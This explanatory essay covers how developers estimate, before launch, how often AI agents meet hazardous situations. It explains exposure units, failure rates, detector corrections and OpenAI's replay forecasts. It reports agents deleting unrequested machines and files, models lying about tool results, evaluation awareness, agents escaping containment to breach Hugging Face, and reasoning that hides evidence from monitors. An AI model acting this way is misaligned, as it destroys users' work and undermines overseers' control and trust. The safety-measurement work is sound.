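# Estimating how often a new AI agent will meet hazardous situations before it is launched

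## What is being estimated and why it is unknown before launch

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses "AI agent" to mean an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling other software or messaging other agents. Companies that build agents replace them every few months, and before each launch they try to estimate how often the new agent will meet situations in which a wrong action would do serious harm. Nobody has assigned the new agent's tasks yet, so developers have to infer the frequency from older records, simulations, small trials and judgement.

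OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 9 July, describes one such situation, which arose in 2026 during OpenAI's internal use of the coding agent GPT-5.6 Sol. A user authorised the agent to delete remote virtual machines (computers that exist as software on a server) named 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find those names where it looked. Without asking, it turned to machines 5, 6 and 7, killed the processes running on them and force-removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. Within days of the release, developers outside OpenAI were reporting deleted files and databases, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental body.

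So OpenAI knew of the hazard before launch, but not how often customers would encounter it. It cautioned that results from its own staff's traffic do not directly measure safety outside the company, because staff and customers use the agent differently.

A *hazardous situation* is a state of a task in which the agent could take an action that would cause serious harm, whether or not it does. When three machines were missing and three similar ones were within reach, the situation was hazardous, and it would have been just as hazardous if the agent had stopped to ask. The *situation frequency* is how often the agent meets a given kind of situation, and the *failure rate* is the share of those occasions on which it takes the harmful action.

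A frequency also needs a denominator, the *exposure unit*, such as a message, a tool call, a task or an hour of running. The choice of unit can change the estimate a lot. Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a session of 50 tool calls contains 0.4 irreversible actions on average, and if they fall at random, about a third of such sessions contain at least one. Anthropic could not make this conversion for its customers because it has no reliable way to link their requests into sessions. Days are an even worse unit because one person can run several agents in parallel. OpenAI reported that by June 2026, staff at the 99th percentile of use were regularly running more than 60 hours of agent work per day.

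Anthropic's figures are *telemetry*, records that a system collects automatically in real use. A developer deciding whether to launch a new agent has telemetry for the *predecessor*, the agent already in service that the new one will replace, but none for the new agent.

### Two rates and a severity

Adding up over all kinds of hazardous situation gives the *misbehaviour rate*, the amount of bad behaviour per unit of use:

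misbehaviour rate = Σ (situation frequency × failure rate)

Weighting each term by the damage that a failure does gives expected harm:

expected harm = Σ (situation frequency × failure rate × severity)

A hypothetical example shows how the frequency of a situation and the failure rate within it combine. Suppose that once in 2,000 tasks, an agent cannot find the item it was told to delete but has access to a similar one, and that it deletes the wrong item in 3% of those cases. That makes 1.5 wrong deletions per 100,000 tasks, or 150 a day at ten million tasks a day. If a successor fails in only 1% of those cases, the count drops to 50 a day. But if users also trust the successor with more server administration, and the situation becomes four times as common, the count rises to 200 a day, which is more than the original agent's total despite the lower failure rate.

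OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a comparison of two models in which almost only the failure rate differs. The company took 54,218 recorded coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn, and had both models produce that turn. GPT-5.6 Sol drew 73 flags for severe misbehaviour (0.135% of tasks) and GPT-6 Astra drew 34 (0.063%). Milder tasks cannot explain the drop, because both models started from the same point in the same tasks. However, the counts don't show how many tasks offered an opening for a severe misstep. If 1% did, Sol failed in 13.5% of those and Astra in 6.3%. If 10% did, the failure rates were 1.35% and 0.63%. Over a whole task, the failure rate is also harder to separate from the frequency of hazardous situations than in a single turn, because an agent's early actions help determine which situations it reaches later.

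Comparisons like this one are vulnerable to *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may lead it to behave better than it would in real use. Astra's written reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of the tasks, and Sol's in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed it, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can only detect awareness that appears in a model's written reasoning.

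The two rates require different evidence. A tester can produce evidence about failure by building the situation a thousand times and watching what the agent does. OpenAI did roughly this with mock workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions, which is close to the virtual-machine case. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of those tests and Astra in 0.0%. With the default policy on when to ask for the user's approval, the figure was 0.0% for both, so a failure rate depends on both the agent and its instructions.

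None of this shows how often real users give instructions that ambiguous, because the testers chose the situations. OpenAI likewise warns that error rates on its sets of difficult prompts do not represent average traffic. Evidence about how often such situations arise has to come from what users ask for, what access they grant and how tidy their systems are. Multiplying a true frequency by a failure rate from unusually hard test cases will also mislead, unless the cases users produce are equally hard.

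Severity is the least settled of the three terms. OpenAI grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval, and level 4 applies only to behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan. These levels rank incidents, but they can't be used to calculate expected harm, because level 3 is not three times as bad as level 1. That calculation requires assigning a cost to each outcome. In *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) use the standard formula from finance, which multiplies each outcome's probability by its cost and adds up the results. They include only outcomes that occurred in testing, so an outcome that never occurred adds nothing to the total, however costly it would be, and they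 warn that rare events may go unobserved.

The most obvious use for these estimates is in deciding whether to launch an agent. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts of this kind have already informed the company's mitigations and deployment decisions. The estimates also help developers plan monitoring. OpenAI runs a misalignment monitor over all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, "with significant compute cost" according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and if people are to review the flags, the company must plan for how many there will be. At ten million tasks a day, Astra's 0.063% rate of severe flags would produce about 6,300, and its 13.62% rate of milder flags about 1.36 million. Developers can also use the estimates to set weights in a training mix that deliberately over-represents hazards, though accuracy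 may matter less there.

### What a clean test rules out

A developer can run the new agent on several thousand real tasks before launch and count the failures, but the number of tasks limits how low a failure rate the test can establish. If each task fails independently with probability p, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound after a clean run is the largest p at which such a run would still happen 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) = 0.05 gives np = ln 20, or about 3, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the general form, in which ln(1/α) replaces 3 and α is the risk of error the tester accepts.

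If a trial of 20,000 tasks produces no harmful deletions, the upper bound on their rate is 3/20,000, or 1.5 per 10,000 tasks. At ten million tasks a day, that bound allows up to 1,500 harmful deletions a day. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and would reach that volume if each user gave it two tasks a day. The calculation multiplies volume by failure probability, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) offers as a first approximation that assumes independent queries under fixed conditions.

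The 1,500 is only an upper limit. The true number may be zero, but it could also be close to the limit. If it were 1,000 a day, a trial of this size would still find no hazardous situations about one time in seven. Lowering the limit to one a day would take 30 million clean tasks before launch, as many as the agent would handle in three full days after launch.

Robotics researchers have had the same problem with smaller numbers. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robot skill had to complete a 100-episode exam without a safety abort. A skill that aborts in 1% of episodes passes this exam 37% of the time, and one that aborts in 2% passes 13% of the time. The paper's upper bound on the abort rate after a clean exam is 3.6% rather than 3%, which matches a two-sided interval. When the researchers re-ran four borderline skills on 300 further layouts each, the abort rates fell into three groups: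 essentially zero, about 1%, and 3–4%.

Trials of agents will usually give a higher upper bound than the formula does. Twenty thousand tasks from 200 engineers at one company are not independent trials, because the same habits and servers recur throughout. A monitor that catches only half of the harmful actions also doubles the bound.

Developers can partly get around this limit by estimating the two rates separately. A trial with no failures only puts an upper bound on their product. With the invented figures from before (the situation arises once in 2,000 tasks, and the agent fails in 3% of cases), 20,000 tasks would contain about ten hazardous situations and 0.3 expected failures, so about three in four such trials would show no failures. A developer who logs the situations as well as the failures would have about ten events to count. The 95% interval for a count of ten is wide, from about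 5 to 18, but it still gives an estimate of how often the situation arises, while the failure count gives only an upper bound. Purpose-built tests can then supply the failure rate.

This helps only with situations that are common enough to count and that somebody thought to look for. OpenAI replays recorded conversations with a new model and puts the lowest rate this method can measure at about one event in 200,000 messages. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million; the chance is just under 10%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) contains a general theorem that, for any fixed scoring rule and any cap on the number of trials, there is a harm rate below which a result of zero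 harms is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) sets out a stopping rule for testing for failures that nobody has thought of. Testers draw inputs independently from one distribution and keep a running upper bound on the probability that the next input will reveal a failure not seen before. They can stop testing once that bound falls below a threshold chosen in advance. The guarantee applies to inputs from the distribution that the testers sampled.

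Long tasks complicate the estimate because an agent can try again after it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider a dangerous task with four milestones and a test in which the agent fails all ten attempts at each. They ask how many attempts the agent could make in real use while its chance of completing the whole task stays at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The answer is up to 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

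### Stand-ins for the missing record

All of these calculations assume that the test resembles the work. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version the transport assumption, under which the agent is no more likely to succeed from any state it reaches in real use than it was from the prepared state in the test. They point out that the test itself does not check this. Running more trials does not help if the tasks do not resemble the work.

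Developers have four main *proxies*, sources of evidence they can use in place of the missing deployment record. The predecessor's traffic shows what real users asked of the old agent, and a developer can count the hazards in it or replay it with the new model. Simulated users are language models that play the role of customers, and they can pose tasks that don't yet appear in any log. In a pilot, a limited group, such as staff or trusted testers, puts the new agent to real use. Experts can estimate how often unrecorded situations will occur from what they know of the tools and the people who will use them.

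Even a good record of past use may not contain the situations that the new agent will meet, because use can change quickly. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues report in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Over the same months, the share of individual users who submitted at least one job that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. A developer would therefore find few hazards peculiar to jobs of that length in a log from January, even after reading all of it.

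## Defining and counting hazardous situations in the same way everywhere

Rates from two proxies are comparable only if they measure the same hazard, over the same exposure unit, with the same *detector*. A detector is the human reviewer, fixed rule or, most often, language model grader that decides which records to count.

Changing the measurement method can make a forecast impossible to check, as happened with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had published estimates of how often the model would misbehave in ChatGPT, and by July 2026 it had real traffic to compare them with. But OpenAI explained in the GPT-5.6 card that its simulation pipeline had changed so much that the rates it now measured for GPT-5.5 were not comparable with the old forecasts, so nobody can tell whether they were accurate. This affected the forecasts for content that OpenAI's policies forbid and those for misaligned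 behaviour, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. OpenAI said it would give priority to making such checks possible for later cards.

In the next card, for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks from 6 to 11. A monitor with more categories can raise more flags even if the agent behaves as before, so totals from the two cards aren't directly comparable. Comparisons within a single card avoid this problem, because OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra through the same procedure, but they can't show whether an earlier forecast came true.

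According to IT Brief Australia, an earlier OpenAI monitor raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations in tens of millions of recorded coding runs by staff. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, that is 0.005%. The replay described earlier gave Sol severe flags on 0.135% of tasks, 27 times the earlier rate. This doesn't mean OpenAI's agents became 27 times worse, because the two rates come from different models, severity labels and units, and many of the 1,000 alerts came from staff who were attacking the system on purpose.

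### One behaviour, several rates

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks, averaging 5 replies and 40 tool calls per task. In 20 of the tasks it deletes files that nobody named, each time with three deletion calls inside one reply. A successor does the same tasks and makes the same bad deletions, but it averages 80 tool calls per task because it checks its work more.

| Exposure unit | First agent | Successor |
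|---|---|---|
| Task | 20 in 10,000 (0.20%) | 20 in 10,000 (0.20%) |
| Reply | 20 in 50,000 (0.04%) | 20 in 50,000 (0.04%) |
| Tool call | 60 in 400,000 (0.015%) | 60 in 800,000 (0.0075%) |

The rate per tool call has halved, although users lose files just as often. Converting a rate per call into a rate per task also takes more than multiplication. If the first agent's bad calls fell at random, a rate of 0.015% per call would put at least one in 0.6% of tasks. The actual figure is 0.2%, because the bad calls come in groups of three within the same task.

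Published rates use all of these units. Williams and colleagues report misbehaviour per 100,000 replies, and their grader labels only the last reply in each sampled conversation. The Astra figures are also based on the last reply, but only in tasks with at least one tool call, so the denominator excludes quick questions that needed no tools. Anthropic's figure for irreversible actions is per tool call.

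The numerator needs a defined unit too, because the same event can be counted as one situation or as thousands. In September 2026, researchers found that OpenAI's agents had been writing on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI refers to this as a single incident, "the wiki incident", but the researchers counted roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

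### Counting the situations that end well

A grader can label whether the agent had a chance to do serious harm (the situation) or whether it did the harm (the behaviour). Most published graders label the behaviour. Nearly all of the categories that Williams and colleagues track describe something the model said or did, such as inventing the result of a tool call. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a safety test for agents that use tools, human annotators rated the risk of the tool calls that the agent had successfully executed. Neither method records cases where an agent considers a dangerous call and decides against it.

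A developer who records only failures loses the denominator of the failure rate. Two agents might each make 40 wrongful deletions in a million tasks, one by failing in 10% of 400 hazardous situations and the other by failing in 0.2% of 20,000. The first needs better judgement, while the second probably needs narrower permissions. Failures are also a biased sample of hazardous situations, because they include only those the old agent handled badly. Its successor may fail in situations that the old agent handled well, and the developer would have no record of those.

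Labelling situations requires a definition that a grader can apply before the agent acts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The situation became hazardous when the search had not shown which job the user meant and the agent was able to delete someone else's. A grader could see this from the record up to that point, and hiding the rest would keep the outcome from influencing the grader's judgement.

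Some published percentages measure neither rate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares sessions in which users approved each action with sessions in which a classifier did. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the user-approved sessions and 2.4% of the classifier-approved ones. Anthropic drew both groups from sessions that its safety pipeline had already flagged, so the percentages don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary sessions.

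### Categories and severity levels

Developers sort hazards in different ways. Anthropic's auto mode article gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, someone has planted hostile instructions in what it reads, or it pursues a goal of its own. The same article sorts more than twenty rules for blocking actions into four groups by what the action does:

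- destroying data or sending it outside
- weakening security
- acting on things the agent has no basis to trust, such as stray credentials
- skipping review or affecting other people's work

OpenAI's workplace tests for Astra use seven kinds of outcome, including unauthorised transactions, service disruption and unauthorised messages to outsiders. The lists overlap, but their categories do not match one to one. An unwanted purchase has its own category at OpenAI but no obvious place in Anthropic's groups, which were written for coding. A list of causes is the least useful kind for estimating how often situations occur, since the cause often depends on the agent. Features of the task, such as an ambiguous name or access to shared data, can carry over from one agent to the next.

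Even within one list, rates may have different denominators. Without the policy on asking for approval, Sol had a misaligned outcome in 18.8% of the workplace tests, but its rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0%. The rate for one category can exceed the overall rate only if OpenAI calculated the category's rate over fewer tests.

A missing category can hide a hazard. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders and must get the customer's confirmation before placing one. The grader could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 test conversations, the grader wrote 114 notes about faults in the confirmation step or the cart and filed 113 of them under brand voice. The automatic gate meant to stop bad versions did not use these scores and reported no failures.

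Severity scales aren't uniform either. On OpenAI's scale from 0 to 4, the lower levels typically cover problems such as overstated confidence. Level 3 depends on what a reasonable user would expect and object to, and it includes disabling monitoring systems, disguising actions to get past security controls and uploading credentials to unapproved services. Level 4 depends on the agent's purpose, so an agent that wiped a company's main database through carelessness would be rated level 3. Only false alarms and artificial tests have triggered level 4 so far.

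Anthropic graded its flagged sessions from 0 to 10 by harm alone. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. A second score records how explicitly the user asked for the action. OpenAI's level 3 combines harm with how explicitly the user asked, so one company's scale cannot be converted into the other's. OpenAI's levels in the GPT-5.6 card are also "not directly comparable" with those in its earlier cards.

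Incident reports use still other thresholds. The OECD's monitor, whose explanations are AI-generated, has two entries on overlapping events from July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) classes the breach as actual harm. OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers the breach and others like it, but states that no direct harm had occurred yet. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but the wiki episode does not clearly belong to either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Under the rules that OpenAI announced in September, an incident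 need not have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern, according to an AFP report in The Standard. A rise in reported incidents after that date may be due partly to the new rules.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

Suppose that a monitor flags 0.30% of tasks. Its *sensitivity*, the share of real cases that it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of clean tasks that it leaves alone, is 99.8%. Flags come from both groups:

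observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a correction from epidemiology that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language-model graders. In the example, the estimator gives 0.0010/0.798, or about 0.125%, so about 125 of 100,000 tasks are real cases. The monitor catches 100 of them. It also flags 0.2% of the remaining 99,875 tasks, which adds about 200 false alarms, so about two-thirds of its flags are false.

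The correction is sensitive to small errors in specificity. With a specificity of 99.9%, the true rate would be 0.25%, and with 99.7% it would be zero. Suppose the developer measured specificity by checking 10,000 clean tasks by hand and found 20 false alarms. The 95% interval for that count runs from about 12 to 31, so the true rate could be between zero and about 0.22%.

The same formula changes the estimate very little when faults are common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) estimates how many add-on "skills" for agents have security vulnerabilities. Its detector had a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, and the correction moved the estimate only from 26.1% to 26.5%. If one skill in a thousand were vulnerable, the same detector would produce about 5,800 false alarms for every 83 real finds. Missed cases can lower the estimate by no more than the true rate, whereas false alarms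 grow with the number of clean records, however rare the hazard is. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pinterest treats sudden rises as suspect until staff have checked them, and applies the correction once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate.

Having people read the flags is often a better remedy. In the example, reading all 300 would leave 100 confirmed cases, and dividing by the 80% sensitivity gives an estimate of 125 without requiring the specificity. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of police crash reports, used a related method. Its first stage narrowed the reports to a group in which 78% were real cases, and the correction was stable within that group. However, the final count still omits any cases the first stage missed.

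Sensitivity is harder to measure because the missed cases are scattered among many unflagged tasks. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged tasks from the example would expect to find only 0.25 missed cases. Developers therefore test their detectors on collected or invented cases, and the measured sensitivity depends on which they use. Anthropic's auto mode classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, but 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. With only 52 cases, the miss rate for real actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Those cases also include only actions that staff noticed, either at the time or in later review.

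A developer can't safely carry these error rates over from the old agent to the new one either. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a calibration across models assumes that the grader behaves the same way on each. OpenAI's monitors read the agent's written reasoning, and agents differ in how much they write down. Sol described planned deletions more explicitly than GPT-5.5 did, so they were easier to detect but not necessarily more common. Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, so the same monitor may catch less of what it does.

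### Agreement between graders

All of these error rates depend on knowing the right answer, and people do not always agree on what it is. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two annotators read each of 160 agent transcripts and agreed on whether the agent had behaved safely in 80.0% of them. A model grader agreed with individual annotators about as often (78.1%). In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators agreed on 210 of 216 transcripts (97.2%). These annotators had a written safety criterion for each case, which probably explains part of the difference, though the transcripts and the annotators' expertise also differed.

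A high agreement rate can hide large disagreements. *AgentBoundary*'s annotators gave the same score for tool-call risk, on a scale from 0 to 3, in 91.5% of repeated ratings. Counting one-point differences as agreement raises this only to 91.7%, so nearly all disagreements were of two points or more. Raw agreement is also a poor measure for rare hazards, since two graders who each flag 1% of tasks at random will agree on about 98% of them. Cohen's kappa is more informative because it corrects for chance agreement. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports kappas of 0.72 and 0.82 between a model grader and human judges, with 25 test cases for each of two agents.

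A user's approval is a poor substitute for a trained reviewer's judgment. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual, but a log without complaints is still weak evidence that nothing dangerous happened.

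### What to fix before launch

Williams and colleagues freeze the grader's prompt before release and run the same grader on real traffic afterwards. For GPT-5.4 they also registered the categories, the scoring rule and a measurement window, from 7 to 21 days after release. A definition for an agent's hazards needs those items and several more:

- The situation, in terms that a grader can check before the agent acts. For example: the user asks for the deletion of a named item, the agent cannot find it, and its permissions allow it to delete another item of the same type.
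- The harmful action, including whether an attempt counts if a safeguard blocks it.
- The exposure unit, with a rule for repeats. Three wrong deletions in one task could count once or three times.
- The traffic that counts. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts and conversations with attachments, so their rates describe the remainder.
- The severity levels, with an example of each and a separate label for what the user authorised.
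- The detector: which model, which prompt, and whether it sees the agent's reasoning.
- The detector's error rates, from a human-checked sample that the developer drew in the same way as the main one.

Developers will still want to improve their graders after launch, and they can do so without losing the comparison if they keep the original records and run the old and new graders on the same sample. When OpenAI's graders changed, Williams and colleagues recomputed the older GPT-5 rates to compare them with those of later models.

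## Replaying a predecessor's chat conversations with the new model

A developer that keeps records of the old model's conversations can cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. This is called *replay*, and the fixed part of the conversation is called the *prefix*. Williams and colleagues replayed ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and compared the forecasts with real traffic.

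Replay measures the new model's failures but assumes that each situation will come up as often as it did in the predecessor's traffic. The forecast can therefore be right only if users bring the new model much the same mix of situations, and the study directly tests whether they do.

Williams, Raymond and Carroll, three of the paper's authors, published a precursor on OpenAI's alignment research blog in December 2025. The 2026 paper slightly refines the precursor's categories of misaligned behaviour. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company's research up to that point could predict whether a real rate would rise very significantly. Forecasting the rate itself is harder.

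### The procedure

Replay has five steps:

1. The developer samples user messages uniformly from the old model's recent traffic and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close to the real product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader prompt for each. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
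5. After release, the same graders run on the new model's real traffic.

The new model writes only one reply, so replay can't capture how users would have responded to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with the "Thinking" versions of four models: roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve its models. It excluded business accounts, conversations with attachments, Temporary Chats, staff traffic, Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses the models. Some of these exclusions probably affect how often hazards appear, since people may choose a temporary chat for sensitive subjects and attached files can contain things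 that users would not type.

The graders, which were GPT-5 Thinking with different prompts, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned content, such as harassment, extremism or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concerned dishonesty about the model's work, such as inventing tool results or claiming to be working in the background.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

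The paper mostly reports *multiplicative error*, which is the larger of the forecast and real rates divided by the smaller. A forecast of 10 per 100,000 has an error of 1.5 if the real rate is 15, and so does a forecast of 15 if the real rate is 10.

This ratio is infinite if one of the counts is zero. To avoid that, the team applied *Jeffreys smoothing*, which turns K flagged replies out of N into the rate

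(K + 1/2) / (N + 1)

Smoothing has the same effect as adding half a flagged reply and half a clean one to the sample. With no flagged replies in 200,000, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. With 200 flagged replies, smoothing makes almost no difference.

For its formal tests, the team used a score that measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were true. For a forecast p and K flagged replies out of N, the score per reply is

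−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

A lower score is better. On average, a forecaster does best under this rule by giving the true rate.

The team compared replay with two simpler methods. The *previous-rate baseline* assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as its predecessor did in real use. The other baseline uses OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that drew bad replies from earlier models. Models fail far more often on these prompts than in ordinary traffic, so the team had to convert the failure rates into estimates for real use. For each category, it fitted a straight line on logarithmic scales relating three earlier models' failure rates on these prompts to their rates in real use, then used the line to predict GPT-5.4's rate. Three points are very few for fitting a line, and this baseline was available for only nine of the content categories.

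### What replay predicted for GPT-5.4

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April, so the results could not have influenced the new forecasts, but those forecasts came too late to inform the launch.

Including retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the median error was 1.5, OpenAI reported, although the largest errors were roughly ten times that. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, with rates per 100,000 replies:

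| Category | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of replay | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
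| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The first row shows replay's best result. GPT-5.4 misreported what its tools had done about three times as often as GPT-5.2, and replay predicted this almost exactly from conversations GPT-5.4 had not taken part in.

The forecast in the last row, for *calculator hacking*, is the least accurate. In this behavior, the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched the web. If the team replayed all of its roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, the forecast of 1.7 comes from about three flagged replies. The real rate would have produced about 70, so chance can't explain the gap. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

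Five of the 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two. All five were too low, which is the worse kind of error for a safety estimate.

### Replay against simpler guesses

Replay predicted the direction of change better than challenging prompts did. Over three launches, a content category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them, and challenging prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for challenging prompts were in extremism, where the models made no errors on the hard prompts, so the method couldn't predict any change. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, replay was right in 20 and challenging prompts in 16.

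The hard prompts also gave some poor estimates of the rates themselves. GPT-5.4 made no errors on the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, and replay had predicted 12.0.

The previous-rate baseline was much harder to beat. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so the study found no support for its main hypothesis, that replay would be more accurate than assuming no change. The published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for GPT-5.4 with either method. Across all 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is weak evidence of replay's value. Some categories are more than a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4,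 replay and the assumption of no change both give a correlation of just under 0.9.

The team found two errors after it had seen the outcomes, and correcting them made replay look worse. One was a mistake in the code for the challenging-prompts estimates. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. Williams and colleagues give the results at each stage:

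| Stage | Replay beat the previous rate | Replay beat challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values come from a test on the average difference in scores. If the two methods were equally good, each category's difference would be equally likely to have either sign. Nine categories give 512 possible combinations of signs, and 24 of them favour replay at least as strongly as the corrected result does, so p = 0.047. This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the authors say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

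The test also gives common misbehaviour much more weight than rare misbehaviour. Replay's poor forecast for fabricated facts hurt its average result about 73 times as much as its better forecast for extremism helped. Without fabricated facts, replay would have had the better average. The overall result therefore gives a developer worried about rare and severe hazards little evidence for or against replay.

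Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better where rates had changed more. It was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, dividing the categories this way favours replay in the first group, because assuming no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 there. The categories also can't be divided this way before launch, when nobody knows which rates will change.

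Before launch, a developer can see where the replay forecast differs from the old model's real rate. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories. Replay was closer than the old rate to GPT-5.4's real rate in four of them (lying about tools, violent wrongdoing, needless requests for confirmation and evaluation awareness) and further from it in the other four (harassment, fabricated facts, calculator hacking and claims of real-world experience). So when replay predicted a large change, choosing it over the old rate was no better than choosing between them at random.

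Part of the problem is that this compares a simulated rate with a real one, so any flaw in the simulation looks like a change in the model. The direction forecasts instead compare simulated rates for both models, which cancels much of the bias the two rates share.

### Changed conversations or a flawed simulation

A forecast can be wrong because users bring the new model different conversations than they brought its predecessor, or because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error with three comparisons. In their notation, 5.4 → 5.2 means GPT-5.4 replying to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and 5.4 → 5.4 means GPT-5.4 replying to prefixes from its own traffic.

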